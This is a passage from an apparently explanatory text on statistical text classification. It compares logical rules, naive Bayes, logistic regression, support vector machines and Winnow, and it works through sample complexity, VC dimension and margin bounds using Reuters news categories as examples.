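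People who work with satisfiability solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true, use the same idea. Sinz's *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints* shows how to write "at most k of n variables are true" as clauses. A clause is a set of conditions joined by "or", and every clause must hold. Without extra variables, "at most 49 of 100" takes C(100,50) clauses, again about 10^29. Adding variables that keep a running count reduces this to 9,752. Sinz's second design, which adds the variables up in binary like an electronic circuit, needs at most 676 clauses and 198 extra variables.

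Adding a layer of logic helps much less if the formula cannot reuse counts. Gurumukhani, Künnemann and Paturi (2024), in *On Extremal Properties of k-CNF*, summarise known results on three-layer formulas, in which "or" joins several formulas that are each an "and" of "or" groups. To express "at least half of n signs", such a formula must have a size of at least 2 to the power of a constant multiple of √n. The best known construction is slightly larger, with √(n × log n) in place of √n. Both sizes grow far more slowly than that of the flat list, which is close to 2^n, but still faster than any fixed power of n.

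Tolerating mistakes has a similar effect. *Approximation by DNF* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2007) showed that, for any fixed error rate, a flat list of clauses with length at most 2 to the power of a multiple of √n can agree with a majority vote of n signs on all but that share of the inputs. This is encouraging for rules, since no text classifier is exact anyway. But this error rate gives all 2^n inputs equal weight, and real stories are a tiny and very uneven selection of them, so an error rate of 5 per cent over all inputs could mean a much higher or lower one over a day's news.

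The small number of real stories is another reason not to take 10^29 too literally. A rule that only had to accept the member stories in an archive would need at most one clause per story. But a clause that listed every word of a story would accept almost nothing else, so the rule would be useless for new stories.

### Letting rules count

The simplest way to avoid the long list is to allow the condition "at least k of these" in a rule, as the scores in the Carnegie Group pilot did in effect. *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms* (Murphy and Pazzani, 1991) describes an algorithm that builds such conditions while learning a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. Rules with counts are still readable, and they remove most of the difference in length between a rule and a weighted sum.

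Beck and colleagues tested the rule learner Lord on a card puzzle. Each example was a hand of four cards from a pack with six ranks and two suits, and the task was to recognise hands with at least two cards of the same rank. Two matching cards can occupy six different pairs of positions in the hand, so a flat rule needs 36 clauses, six for each rank. They left one of the six pairs of positions for each rank out of the training examples. Ordinary rule learners learn the five pairs they have seen and miss the sixth. The version of Lord that could count learned, for each rank, that at least two of the four cards must have it, so it also recognised the pairs it had never seen. A flat list therefore takes time to write and also requires a learning algorithm to have separate examples of each combination.

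The same program did badly on real data. Over 29 data sets, the counting version of Lord did worse than the ordinary version on 24, tied on three and did better on two, and its accuracy averaged three percentage points lower. The search may be partly responsible, since skipping the step in which the program broadened its rules improved the results on many data sets. But the ordinary version's success suggests that real categories are often unlike the card puzzle, and that a few plain clauses can describe them well.

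### When a few words decide

In the k-of-n argument, n is the number of signs that matter to a category, not the size of the vocabulary. If the word *wheat* alone settled whether a story belonged to the Wheat category, the rule would have one condition whether the collection had 100 different words or 10,000. Finding *wheat* among more words would take longer, but an expert would hardly notice.

The number of rules also depends on how evenly the evidence is spread. Suppose five signs have weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so a strong sign can determine the answer regardless of the weaker ones. For any threshold, a list of at most five clauses gives the same answers as adding the weights. With 100 weights that double like this, 100 clauses are enough. The number of clauses becomes enormous when the signs are about equally strong and many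 of them must occur together. The three largest weights that Dumais and colleagues computed for Interest were nearly the same, which is closer to the equal case, but their classifier also used hundreds of other words.

When thousands of relevant words carry much the same evidence, a rule may need only a few of them, even if the vocabulary grows tenfold. Gabrilovich and Markovitch (2004), in *Text Categorization with Many Redundant Features*, found text categories like this, on which a learned decision tree did better than a support vector machine that used every word. They note that in most earlier studies, support vector machines had done best when they kept the whole vocabulary. Joachims had thought complete redundancy unlikely, and he seems to have been right for most of the collections that researchers had studied.

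## How do linear and logistic regression combine thousands of variables?

Estimating probabilities directly, like writing logical rules, is difficult when the evidence lies in combinations of words. The direct method classifies a story by looking up how often past stories with exactly the same words belonged to the category, but the table would be too large because it needs a row for every possible combination of words.

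Suppose the table gives the probability of every combination of n words, each present or absent, among members of a category and among non-members. There are 2^n combinations, so each class needs 2^n − 1 numbers (the last one follows because the probabilities add up to 1). One more number gives the share of stories that are members, for a total of 2 × (2^n − 1) + 1, or 2^(n+1) − 1. Five words need 63 numbers, twenty need about two million, and thirty need about 2.1 billion.

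Nobody could fill in such a table from data. With thirty words, the 9,603 Reuters training stories could cover at most one in 100,000 of the possible combinations. A new story would nearly always have a combination that no earlier story had.

### The case against probability

Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, pointed out that a table storing a decision for every combination of variables is impractical, that estimating all its entries is harder still, and that it has no entry to use for a combination it does not contain. Researchers who built expert systems later used similar arguments against probability in general. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, recalls his surprise as a new student at Stanford in the early 1980s at hearing that probability was a poor measure of uncertainty. A common argument before 1985 was that no expert could supply the 2^N numbers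 needed for N variables once N passed a dozen or so, and that the only alternative was to make false assumptions about independence. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, put more emphasis on the lack of data for estimating the probabilities.

Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, agreed that the full table was hopeless. A patient with fifty or sixty findings, he wrote, probably has a combination that no one else has ever had. But he thought the objection to assuming independence was much weaker, because if the meaning of each symptom changed drastically with every combination of other symptoms, no method of diagnosis could work, with or without probabilities.

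When symptoms go together, Charniak suggested adding a variable for whatever connects them. For example, hardening of the arteries can lead to left heart syndrome, in which blood backs up into the lungs, so a patient with one lung symptom is likely to have another. Once a program has a variable for the syndrome, it can treat the lung symptoms as independent. The variable requires one extra number and resembles the named concepts that shorten a set of rules.

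Heckerman's own work went further in this direction with Bayesian networks. An expert states which variables depend directly on which others, so the program needs only the probabilities of each variable given those it directly depends on. His example is credit card fraud, with variables for fraud, the cardholder's age and sex, a recent petrol purchase and a recent jewellery purchase. Petrol depends only on fraud, while jewellery depends on fraud, age and sex. If each variable had two values, the network would need 13 numbers instead of the 31 in a full joint probability table.

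### Naive Bayes adds up the evidence

Naive Bayes, the method Joachims used for his word bands, makes the strongest assumption of this kind. It assumes that, among both members and non-members of the category, whether one word occurs has no bearing on whether another does. Within each class, the probability of a combination is then the product of the probabilities for its words. Each word needs one probability per class, so the number of probabilities to estimate falls from 2^(n+1) − 1 to 2n + 1. For the 9,962 words that Joachims kept from the Reuters stories, the total is 19,925.

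Suppose an archive holds 100 stories, of which 20 are about interest rates. The word *rate* occurs in 12 of those 20 stories and in 8 of the other 80, so it is six times as common among members (60 per cent against 10). The word *prime* occurs in 6 of the 20 and 2 of the 80, so it is twelve times as common. For a story that contains both, naive Bayes gives

odds = 20/80 × 6 × 12 = 18

Odds of 18 to 1 mean a probability of about 95 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: −1.4 + 1.8 + 2.5 = 2.9, which is the natural logarithm of 18.

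An absent word also counts as evidence. A story without *rate* is less likely to be about interest rates, because 40 per cent of members lack the word and 90 per cent of non-members do. The logarithm of 40/90 is −0.8. The presence of *rate* therefore changes the total by 1.8 − (−0.8) = 2.6 compared with its absence, and the same calculation for *prime* gives 2.8. Collecting everything else into one constant gives

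log-odds = −2.5 + 2.6 × *rate* + 2.8 × *prime*

This is a linear model, with a weight for each word and a threshold of zero. Minsky and Papert derived the general result and found it "astounding" that a linear formula has the lowest error rate possible with these variables if the independence assumption holds. After the conversion, n + 1 numbers are enough to classify stories.

The assumption is false for text. If *interest* occurred in exactly the same stories as *rate*, it would add no information, but naive Bayes would multiply the odds by six again, raising them to 108 to 1. Dumais and colleagues still call the method surprisingly effective. An overstated probability doesn't harm a yes-or-no decision as long as the story stays on the right side of the threshold.

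### Linear regression fits the weights together

Regression chooses all the weights together, whereas naive Bayes computes each weight from the counts for one word alone. In linear regression, each training story has a target of 1 if it belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. The method of least squares finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between scores and targets. Dumais and colleagues mention several groups that applied regression models to text from 1991 onwards.

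Fitting the weights together avoids counting the same evidence twice. If the words *interest* and *rate* always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects the scores, so the fit splits one combined weight between them.

The squared difference is an odd measure of error for a yes-or-no question, though. If a member's correct value is 1, a score of 1.8 is on the right side of a threshold of 0.5 but has a squared error of 0.64, while a score of 0.4 is on the wrong side and has a squared error of only 0.36. Least squares may therefore lower the scores of obvious cases instead of correcting mistakes. The scores also are not probabilities, because they can fall below 0 or above 1.

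### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the same weighted sum but treats it as the logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability that a story belongs to the category, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not, each w is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Calling the sum z and solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The probability approaches 1 as the sum grows but never reaches it.

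A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, whatever they were before. It raises a probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but one of 99 per cent to only 99.5 per cent. Small weights can also add up. A word with a weight of 0.1 raises a probability of 50 per cent to just 52.5 per cent, but forty such words in one story raise it from 50 per cent to 98 per cent.

The "at least 3 of 100 signs" category also fits this form. If every sign has a weight of 10 and the constant is −25, a story with two signs has a sum of −5 and a probability of 0.7 per cent, while a story with three has a sum of 5 and a probability of 99.3 per cent.

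Logistic regression chooses its weights by measuring how badly each set of weights does on the training stories. The measure is the log loss, which is −ln(p) for a member and −ln(1 − p) for a non-member. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a film review that a classifier rates as favourable with probability 0.70. The loss is 0.36 if the review is favourable and 1.2 if it is unfavourable. A probability of 0.01 for a true member gives a loss of 4.6, and the loss has no upper limit, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The weights with the lowest total loss are those that make the indexers' decisions most probable.

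No formula gives the best weights directly. A program starts with weights of zero, goes through the training stories and adjusts the weights after each one:

new weight = old weight + rate × (y − p) × x

The label y is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, p is the probability that the current weights give, and "rate" is a chosen step size. The weights of the words in the story go up if p is too low and down if it is too high. An absent word has x = 0, so its weight does not change. A 200-word story changes at most 200 weights, plus the constant, whether the vocabulary has 1,000 words or 100,000.

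Jurafsky and Martin compare this process to walking downhill in a canyon, always in the steepest direction. The log loss is convex, so the canyon has no side valleys to get stuck in, and small enough steps lead to the lowest loss from any starting point. The algorithms that build clauses one condition at a time have no such guarantee.

### Three stories by hand

The three short "stories" below illustrate the update with a step size of 1 and no constant. The first and third are about interest rates.

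| Story | Label | Sum before | p | Adjustment | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prime rate cut | yes | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | *prime* 0.5, *rate* 0.5, *cut* 0.5 |
| dlrs group sees | no | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | *dlrs* −0.5, *group* −0.5, *sees* −0.5 |
| rate dlrs | yes | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | *rate* 1.0, *dlrs* 0 |

A new story, "prime dlrs", scores 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.62. The weight for *dlrs* is back at zero because the word has occurred in one member and one non-member.

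The adjustments shrink as the predictions improve. On a second pass, the first story has a sum of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88, so the weight of each of its words rises by only 0.12. After the second pass, "prime dlrs" has a probability of 0.66.

The word *cut* has the same weight as *prime*, although it could just as well come from a story about jobs. The program raised both weights because the words occurred in the same story from the category, and only more stories can give them different weights. Something similar happens in Jurafsky and Martin's worked example. The first training review is favourable but contains two negative words, so the count of negative words gets a positive weight of 0.1, which later reviews would have to reverse.

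Logistic regression and naive Bayes use formulas of the same form but learn the weights differently. Logistic regression has the practical advantage of learning its weights jointly, so correlated words do not count double and people can add many variables without much worry (O'Connor, 2020). Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found that logistic regression has the lower error when examples are plentiful, though naive Bayes may need fewer examples to approach its own, higher error.

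### The weights for Interest

Except for *cut*, the words in the three stories come from the weights that Dumais and colleagues printed for Interest. Their model was a support vector machine, and its weights can be read the same way as a logistic regression's.

| Counts for Interest | Weight | Counts against | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *prime* | 0.70 | *dlrs* | −0.71 |
| *rate* | 0.67 | *world* | −0.35 |
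| *interest* | 0.63 | *sees* | −0.33 |
| *rates* | 0.60 | *year* | −0.25 |
| *discount* | 0.46 | *group* | −0.24 |

An expert would probably have chosen every word on the left but hardly any on the right, because none of those words has a meaning opposed to interest rates. They seem typical of company news, which may mention interest payments and a tax rate. The positive words alone could put such a story in the category, but *dlrs* keeps it out because its weight almost exactly cancels that of *prime*.

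Even someone who thought of *dlrs* would have trouble using it in a rule. The condition "not *dlrs*" would reject every story that mentions a sum in dollars, including a report that a central bank had lent the money market 500 mln dlrs. A linear model gives the word a negative weight, which only lowers the story's total score. A story with *prime*, *rate* and *dlrs* still scores 0.66, and adding *interest* brings it to 1.29.

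### Penalising large weights

Fitting thousands of weights creates a problem that a person writing thirty patterns does not have. If a word happens to occur only in members of the category, raising its weight keeps lowering the log loss, so the weight grows for as long as the program runs. This would happen with the three stories above, because some weights classify them all correctly, and doubling those weights would make every probability more extreme and the loss smaller.

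Real collections behave the same way. Joachims reported that for all 23 of his medical categories, and many of the Reuters ones, some set of weights separates members from non-members perfectly. He took this as a sign that linear models suit text, but the medical collection had 15,561 words and 10,000 training documents. With more words than documents, such weights usually exist even for labels assigned by coin toss, so separating the training documents is weak evidence that the category has a linear form.

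Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Two penalties are common, and the person running the program sets their strength by choosing a number, α.

- L2 adds α times the sum of the squared weights.
- L1 adds α times the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs.

If the only training story belongs to the category and contains a single word, that word's weight grows without limit unless there is a penalty. With a penalty strength of α = 0.1, the weight settles at about 1.18 under L2 and 2.20 under L1. With α = 0.5, it settles at 0.40 under L2 and at exactly zero under L1.

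L1 removes words altogether because it pulls tiny weights towards zero as strongly as large ones. A word's weight stays at zero if moving it away from zero would reduce the loss more slowly than it increases the penalty. L2's pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so it leaves most words with small weights. If two words always occur together and need a combined weight of 2, L2 gives each a weight of 1, because the penalty is then 2α, compared with 4α for weights of 2 and 0. The L1 penalty is 2α in both cases.

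L1 therefore produces a short list of words, which is easier for a person to check and closer to a written rule. L2 fits Joachims's idea that a good text classifier should combine many weakly informative words. People usually choose α by trying several values and scoring each on labelled stories kept out of the fitting.

### How the linear support vector machine differs

A linear support vector machine chooses its weights differently from the other linear models. In the simplest version, the program finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that score every member at least 1 above the threshold and every non-member at least 1 below it. Smaller weights correspond to a wider gap, or margin, between the two groups, so maximising the margin amounts to an L2 penalty. If no weights separate the groups, the program allows exceptions and adds a penalty for each one in proportion to how far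 it falls short.

The table compares each method's loss for a member at different scores relative to the threshold. Least squares here uses targets of 1 for members and −1 for non-members.

| Member's score | Least squares | Log loss | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong side) | 4 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly right) | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |

Least squares can penalize a story that belongs to the category and is clearly classified correctly as much as one that is misclassified. Logistic regression gives every story at least a small penalty. The support vector machine gives no penalty to stories far enough on the right side of the boundary, so removing them all from the training set would leave the weights unchanged. Only the stories at the margin or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, affect the weights.

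Joachims's main argument for the method was that its complexity depends on the width of the margin, not on the number of variables. This is why he could use all 9,962 words.

The scores of a support vector machine are not probabilities, so Dumais and colleagues converted them by fitting a logistic curve to the scores afterwards. This let them compare scores across categories. Training on a 266 MHz PC took less than two seconds for each of the ten largest categories, compared with about 70 seconds for a decision tree. They credit this speed to a new algorithm by Platt, one of the group, which was about 30 times faster than the popular method of the time. To classify a story, the program added up at most 300 numbers.

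### Exactly one of two

All these methods have the same limit as the Wheat rule, because they all end in a weighted sum of single words. Suppose an editor wants stories about the domestic affairs of Iran or Iraq, and assumes that any story naming both countries is about the war between them. The editor then needs the rule "exactly one of *Iran* and *Iraq*", which no weights can express.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for the Wheat rule. Let a and b be the two weights and t the threshold. The two accepted stories name one country each, so a and b are each at least t, and a + b is at least 2t. One rejected story names neither country and the other names both, so 0 and a + b are each less than t. Adding these two inequalities gives a + b less than 2t, which contradicts the previous bound.

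If the four cases are equally common, minimizing log loss sets both weights and the constant to zero, which gives every story a probability of 0.5. Minsky and Papert describe the same situation with coin tosses. Each of two variables on its own looks like a random toss and carries no information about the class, but together they determine it.

A weighted sum can express 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two variables, according to the lecture notes *The XOR Problem*. For example, it expresses "*Iran* but not *Iraq*" with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1. The only exceptions are "exactly one" and its opposite, "both or neither". With more variables the share falls quickly, to 104 of 256 functions for three variables and 1,882 of 65,536 for four, though an editor would not want most of the functions that are lost.

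### What the remedies cost

One solution is to add a variable for the product of the two words, which is 1 only if both occur. The sum *Iran* + *Iraq* − 2 × (*Iran* × *Iraq*) is then 1 if exactly one of the words occurs and 0 otherwise. This takes one extra weight if someone knows which pair matters, but nearly 50 million if nobody does, because every pair of words then needs its own. Jurafsky and Martin describe an approach that needs fewer weights, in which a program creates variables only for combinations that occur in the training data. Even so, a story with 200 different words contains 19,900 pairs.

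A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two stories, makes it possible to use all the word pairs without listing them. If two stories have m words in common, the kernel (m + 1)² equals 1 + 3m + 2 × (the number of word pairs they share), so one multiplication takes every shared pair into account. The support vector machine then scores a new story by a weighted sum of its similarities to training stories. The amount of computation now depends on the number of stories instead of the number of word pairs. Fitting may involve the similarities between all 46 million pairs of the 9,603 Reuters training stories, and classifying a story means comparing it with every support vector. The model also no longer has a list of word weights that people can read.

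A decision tree can test for *Iran* first and then for *Iraq* in both branches, which classifies the example correctly with three tests. These tests are hard to find because most tree algorithms choose one at a time. Testing for *Iran* alone leaves each branch with the same share of members as before, so the useful test looks no better than an irrelevant one. Each test also divides the training stories, so ten in a row can split 9,603 stories into 1,024 groups of about nine.

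A neural network puts a layer of additional weighted sums, called hidden units, between the words and the answer. For the example, one hidden unit switches on if at least one of the two words occurs, and another switches on unless both occur. The final sum accepts the story if both units are on. Nobody writes these units by hand, because the network fits their weights along with the rest. *Breaking Through*, from the same lecture notes, explains that kernels and networks both create new variables for which a weighted sum is enough, but a person chooses the kernel's variables in advance, while a network derives its variables from data. With hidden units, the loss is no longer convex, so fitting can stop at weights that are not the best.

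The table shows how many numbers each method has to fit for Joachims's 9,962 words.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Can express "exactly one of two" |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single words | 9,963 | no |
| Naive Bayes | 19,925 | no |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | 996,401 | yes |
| Logistic regression with all pairs | 49,625,704 | yes |
| Full table of probabilities | a number with about 3,000 digits | yes |

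Doubling the vocabulary roughly doubles the number of parameters in the network, quadruples the number of word pairs, and squares the size of the full table of word combinations.

Combinations of words mattered little for the Reuters stories. When Joachims used kernels that cover products of up to five words, his breakeven score rose from 84.2 per cent for the linear version to about 86 per cent. Dumais and colleagues reached 87 per cent with a weighted sum of 300 words per category, although they scored it on a slightly different set of categories.

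## How many examples does a model with thousands of weights need?

Joachims had 9,603 Reuters stories for training, but logistic regression on the single words in his vocabulary has 9,963 numbers to fit. A system of 9,603 linear equations cannot determine 9,963 unknowns. The model may still classify new stories well, because many different sets of weights may work. For some methods, the number of examples needed to find a good set doubles with every added word, and for others it hardly changes.

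### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a program predicts a story's category from its length, divided into ten ranges, and needs ten examples in each range. That takes 100 stories. If the program also uses the hour of publication, again in ten ranges, there are 100 combinations and it needs 1,000 stories. With n variables there are 10^n combinations, so ten variables would take 100 billion stories. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality. He encountered it in dynamic programming, which plans a series of decisions by computing a value for every possible state.

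Words that are either present or absent cause the same problem, but more slowly. Fourteen such words already have 16,384 possible combinations, more than the number of stories Joachims had.

Real stories occupy only a tiny part of this space, though. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training stories most similar to a new one and copies their categories. It was the best of the four older methods that Joachims tried, on both the Reuters stories and the medical abstracts, even though it should do badly when the space is mostly empty. The curse of dimensionality depends on how widely the data spread out, and the number of variables only sets an upper limit on that.

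### Why a linear model's capacity is n + 1

A linear model does not need to estimate each cell separately because it assumes that a word has the same effect in all of them. A story that contains *prime* therefore helps the program estimate the word's effect in every other story with that word, whatever else is in it.

The usual measure of how much a type of model can memorise is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of examples for which the model can reproduce every possible labelling. A table with a row for each combination of n words can reproduce any labelling of all 2^n combinations, so its VC dimension is 2^n. The VC dimension of a linear model is n + 1. With fourteen words, the table has a VC dimension of 16,384 and the linear model has one of 15.

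A linear model with a constant and one weight for each of n words can fit some sets of n + 1 examples however they are labelled. One such set has a story with none of the words and n stories with exactly one word each. The constant is 1 if the story with none of the words is a member and −1 if it is not. Each word's weight is then 0, 2 or −2, whichever puts that word's story on the correct side of zero. No set of n + 2 examples can be fitted under every labelling. With two words, for example, there are only four possible stories, and no linear model can reproduce the labelling in which the members are the stories with exactly one of *Iran* and *Iraq*.

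Ng and Jordan cite the standard result that a linear classifier chosen to make as few training errors as possible comes close to the best linear classifier with a number of examples proportional to n, and that in the worst case it needs that many. This is far fewer than 2^n. The guaranteed gap between their error rates shrinks roughly as √(n/m), where m is the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. But Joachims had slightly more words than stories, and at that ratio the result guarantees nothing, so it can't explain why his classifier worked.

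### Separating coin-toss labels

If a model can reproduce any labels at all, doing well on its training examples tells us nothing. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out when this happens by counting how many labellings of m examples a linear model with d weights can reproduce. With a constant, d is n + 1. The count is

2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)]

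where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, as before. The proof adds one example at a time. Every labelling that the model could already reproduce extends to the new example in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary between members and non-members can pass exactly through the new example, and counting those cases is the same problem with one weight fewer.

For the four possible stories made from two words, m is 4 and d is 3, and the formula gives 14 of 16 labellings. That matches the 14 functions of two variables that a weighted sum can express. For three words it gives 128 of 256, but the true number is 104. The formula is exact only for examples in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. The eight possible stories made from three words violate this because, for any given word, the four stories that lack it lie in one plane,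 which reduces the number of labellings the model can reproduce.

Now suppose a coin toss decides each example's label. The chance that a linear model with d weights can separate m examples perfectly by label equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses. It is exactly one half when there are two examples per weight. With 1,000 weights, the chance is 99 per cent for 1,900 examples, 50 per cent for 2,000 and about 1.5 per cent for 2,100. Cover concluded that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two random examples per weight.

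Joachims had fewer stories than weights. If his stories had been in general position, some set of weights would have separated every category perfectly. Many Reuters categories could be separated this way, but not all, so his stories were not in general position and the theorem doesn't apply exactly to his data. Two stories with the same words but different categories would be enough to prevent perfect separation.

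### Logistic regression without a solution

Unless there is a penalty on large weights, perfect separation also makes the weights of logistic regression grow without limit, so the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated when to expect this in large data sets whose inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

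If the labels are unrelated to the inputs and both labels are equally common, Cover's limit applies, so a solution almost certainly exists with more than two examples per variable and almost certainly doesn't with fewer. More examples are needed if one label is rare or if the inputs predict the labels well, since predictable labels are easier to separate. When 90 per cent of examples have the same label, the theoretical limit is 0.255 variables per example, or about four examples per variable. Candès and Sur checked this by simulating 50 data sets of 4,000 examples for each setting. A solution existed in every data set with fewer than 0.24 variables per example and in none with more than 0.28.

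Most news categories are much rarer than that. For a category that holds 1 per cent of stories, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.052 variables per example, or 19 examples per variable. By that standard, 9,603 stories would support about 500 words.

Candès and Sur allow the inputs to be correlated in almost any way. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends their result to other models of yes-or-no outcomes and to elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes the Gaussian. Word counts don't follow an elliptical distribution, because nearly all of them are zero.

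The problem is worse for text, because a single word that occurs only in members or only in non-members is enough to cause it, no matter how many other stories there are. Candès and Sur note that this partial separation has zero probability with their Gaussian inputs. In a news collection, however, it is almost unavoidable. If a category holds 1 per cent of the stories, an unrelated word that occurs in three stories has a 97 per cent chance of occurring only in non-members. Joachims kept every word that occurred at least three times, so without a penalty almost none of his categories would have had finite weights.

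The lack of a solution is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the weights or the probabilities, which drift towards 0 and 1, but it matters less for yes-or-no decisions. When the training stories are completely separable and the weights are already large, a correctly classified story with a score of z adds about e^(−z) to the loss. A story with a score of 10 therefore adds about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. Because the stories closest to the boundary dominate the total, the best way to reduce the loss is to move the boundary as far from them as possible. A support vector machine also maximizes this distance, called the margin.

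### Margins and the length of a story

When many sets of weights fit the training examples, they can disagree about a new one. Cover called a new example ambiguous if one boundary that separates the training examples would accept it and another would reject it. If the labels are assigned by coin toss and the number of weights is large, practically every new example is ambiguous until there are two training examples per weight. Beyond that, with b examples per weight, the ambiguous share is 1/(b − 1), which is one half at three examples per weight and one tenth at eleven. Dumais and colleagues used 300 words per category and had about 32 stories per weight, which would leave about 3 per cent of new stories ambiguous.

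Cover warned that he had left out two things that help in practice. Examples of a real category tend to cluster, and some training methods put the boundary midway between the groups. The theory of margins deals with both.

The simplest margin result concerns the perceptron, a 1950s algorithm that reads stories one at a time and changes its weights only after a mistake. It adds the story's values to the weights if it missed a member and subtracts them if it accepted a non-member. Suppose some ideal set of weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, puts every story at least a distance g on the correct side of zero. Suppose also that no story's list of values has a length greater than R, where length is the square root of the sum of the squares.

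1. Multiply each of the program's weights by the corresponding ideal weight and add the results. Every mistake raises this total by at least g, so after M mistakes it is at least M × g.
2. A mistake also changes the length of the program's own weights. Because the story was on the wrong side, the squared length rises by at most R², so after M mistakes the length is at most R × √M.
3. The total in the first step can never be greater than the length in the second. So M × g is at most R × √M, and M is at most (R/g)².

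The limit on mistakes does not depend on the number of variables. Joachims scaled every document to a length of 1, so R is 1. With a margin of 0.1, the perceptron would make at most 100 mistakes when classifying each of his 9,603 stories before seeing its label, and a vocabulary ten times larger would not change that limit.

This holds only as long as the margin stays wide relative to the length of the vectors that represent the stories. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, points out that irrelevant variables spread the data out without changing the margin, and accuracy depends on the ratio of the margin to the spread. Suppose one variable decides the category and each of the n variables is either 1 or −1. The margin is 1, but the squared length of each example is n, so the limit on mistakes rises in proportion to n.

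Text is different because most words are absent from any given story. An absent word has a value of 0 and adds nothing to the length, so a story with 200 different words has a squared length of 200 whether the vocabulary has 10,000 words or 100,000. Joachims, citing Kivinen and others, similarly argued that support vector machines suit problems in which many variables matter but each example contains few of them.

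He also tested the margin theory indirectly. He computed a capacity estimate from the margin for each kernel setting and chose the setting with the lowest estimate, rather than trying the settings on held-out stories. For polynomial kernels this gave a breakeven point of 86.0 per cent, compared with 86.2 for the best single setting. This is a modest success, since the worst polynomial setting was only two points lower.

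### When only a few words matter

When a category depends on only a few words, the number of examples needed can grow far more slowly than the vocabulary. Suppose an editor's rule accepts a story if it contains any of three particular words, and a program has to discover which three. A vocabulary of 9,962 words has about 165 billion sets of three. In principle, the program could keep every set that agrees with the labels so far and classify each new story by their majority vote. Each mistake would then eliminate at least half of the remaining sets. The correct set always remains, and 38 halvings would leave less than one set, so the program can make at most 37 mistakes.

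Keeping such a list is impractical. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a linear model called Winnow that comes within a constant factor of this without one. Every word starts with a weight of 1, and the threshold is half the number of words. The program changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. If it missed a member, it doubles the weights of the words in the story, and if it accepted a non-member, it sets them to zero.

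For a rule that accepts any of k words, the number of mistakes is at most 2k × log₂ n + 2.

- A story that the program wrongly rejected must contain at least one of the k words, so that word's weight doubles. The weight can never go above n, so it can double at most log₂ n times. That allows k × log₂ n such mistakes.
- A non-member never contains any of the k words, so zeroing never damages them. Each zeroing removes at least half of the starting total of n, and each doubling adds at most that much. So there can be at most two more zeroings than doublings.

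If only three of 9,962 words matter, the limit is 81 mistakes. Expanding the vocabulary tenfold would raise it by 20. The perceptron adjusts its weights by adding and subtracting instead of multiplying. Littlestone cites experiments by Hampson and Volper in which one such method's mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant variables.

The guarantee is weaker for the "at least k of n signs" categories that lists of clauses handle poorly. For a category that requires 3 of 5 signs, a second version of Winnow makes at most about 2,030 mistakes with the Reuters vocabulary. This worst-case bound is probably much higher than the number of mistakes in practice, but it still grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

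Littlestone's limits apply to the number of mistakes a program makes, and it might have to read many more stories than that before it has made them all. The limits also require labels without errors, which no team of indexers produces. In the version that sets weights to zero, one wrongly labelled story can permanently remove a useful word. The second version divides the weights instead, so they can recover.

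Ng proved a similar result for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. If a model with a few moderate weights does well, the number of examples needed to get close to it grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. With an L2 penalty, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to the number of variables for some problems, even though a single variable decides the label.

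The reason is a property called rotational invariance. Rotating two variables replaces them with two blends of both, just as rotating a map turns north and east into new directions. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, and so does a support vector machine. These methods therefore don't favor an explanation that uses one original word over one that blends thousands, and only more data can rule out the blends. An L1 penalty favors single words, as do decision trees and most methods that select words before fitting, such as the one Dumais and colleagues used.

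Ng compared the L1 and L2 penalties in simulations with 100 examples and up to 1,000 variables, only one of which mattered. He averaged the results of at least 100 runs and used 30 per cent of each data set to choose the strength of the penalty. As he added irrelevant variables, the error with L1 barely changed, while the error with L2 rose towards 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The results were similar when three variables mattered, and when each variable mattered half as much as the one before.

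His inputs were Gaussian, so every irrelevant variable added noise to every example, which is the unfavourable case for L2. News stories are much closer to the favourable case, because most words are absent from any one story and many words carry a little evidence.

### Naive Bayes and the logarithm

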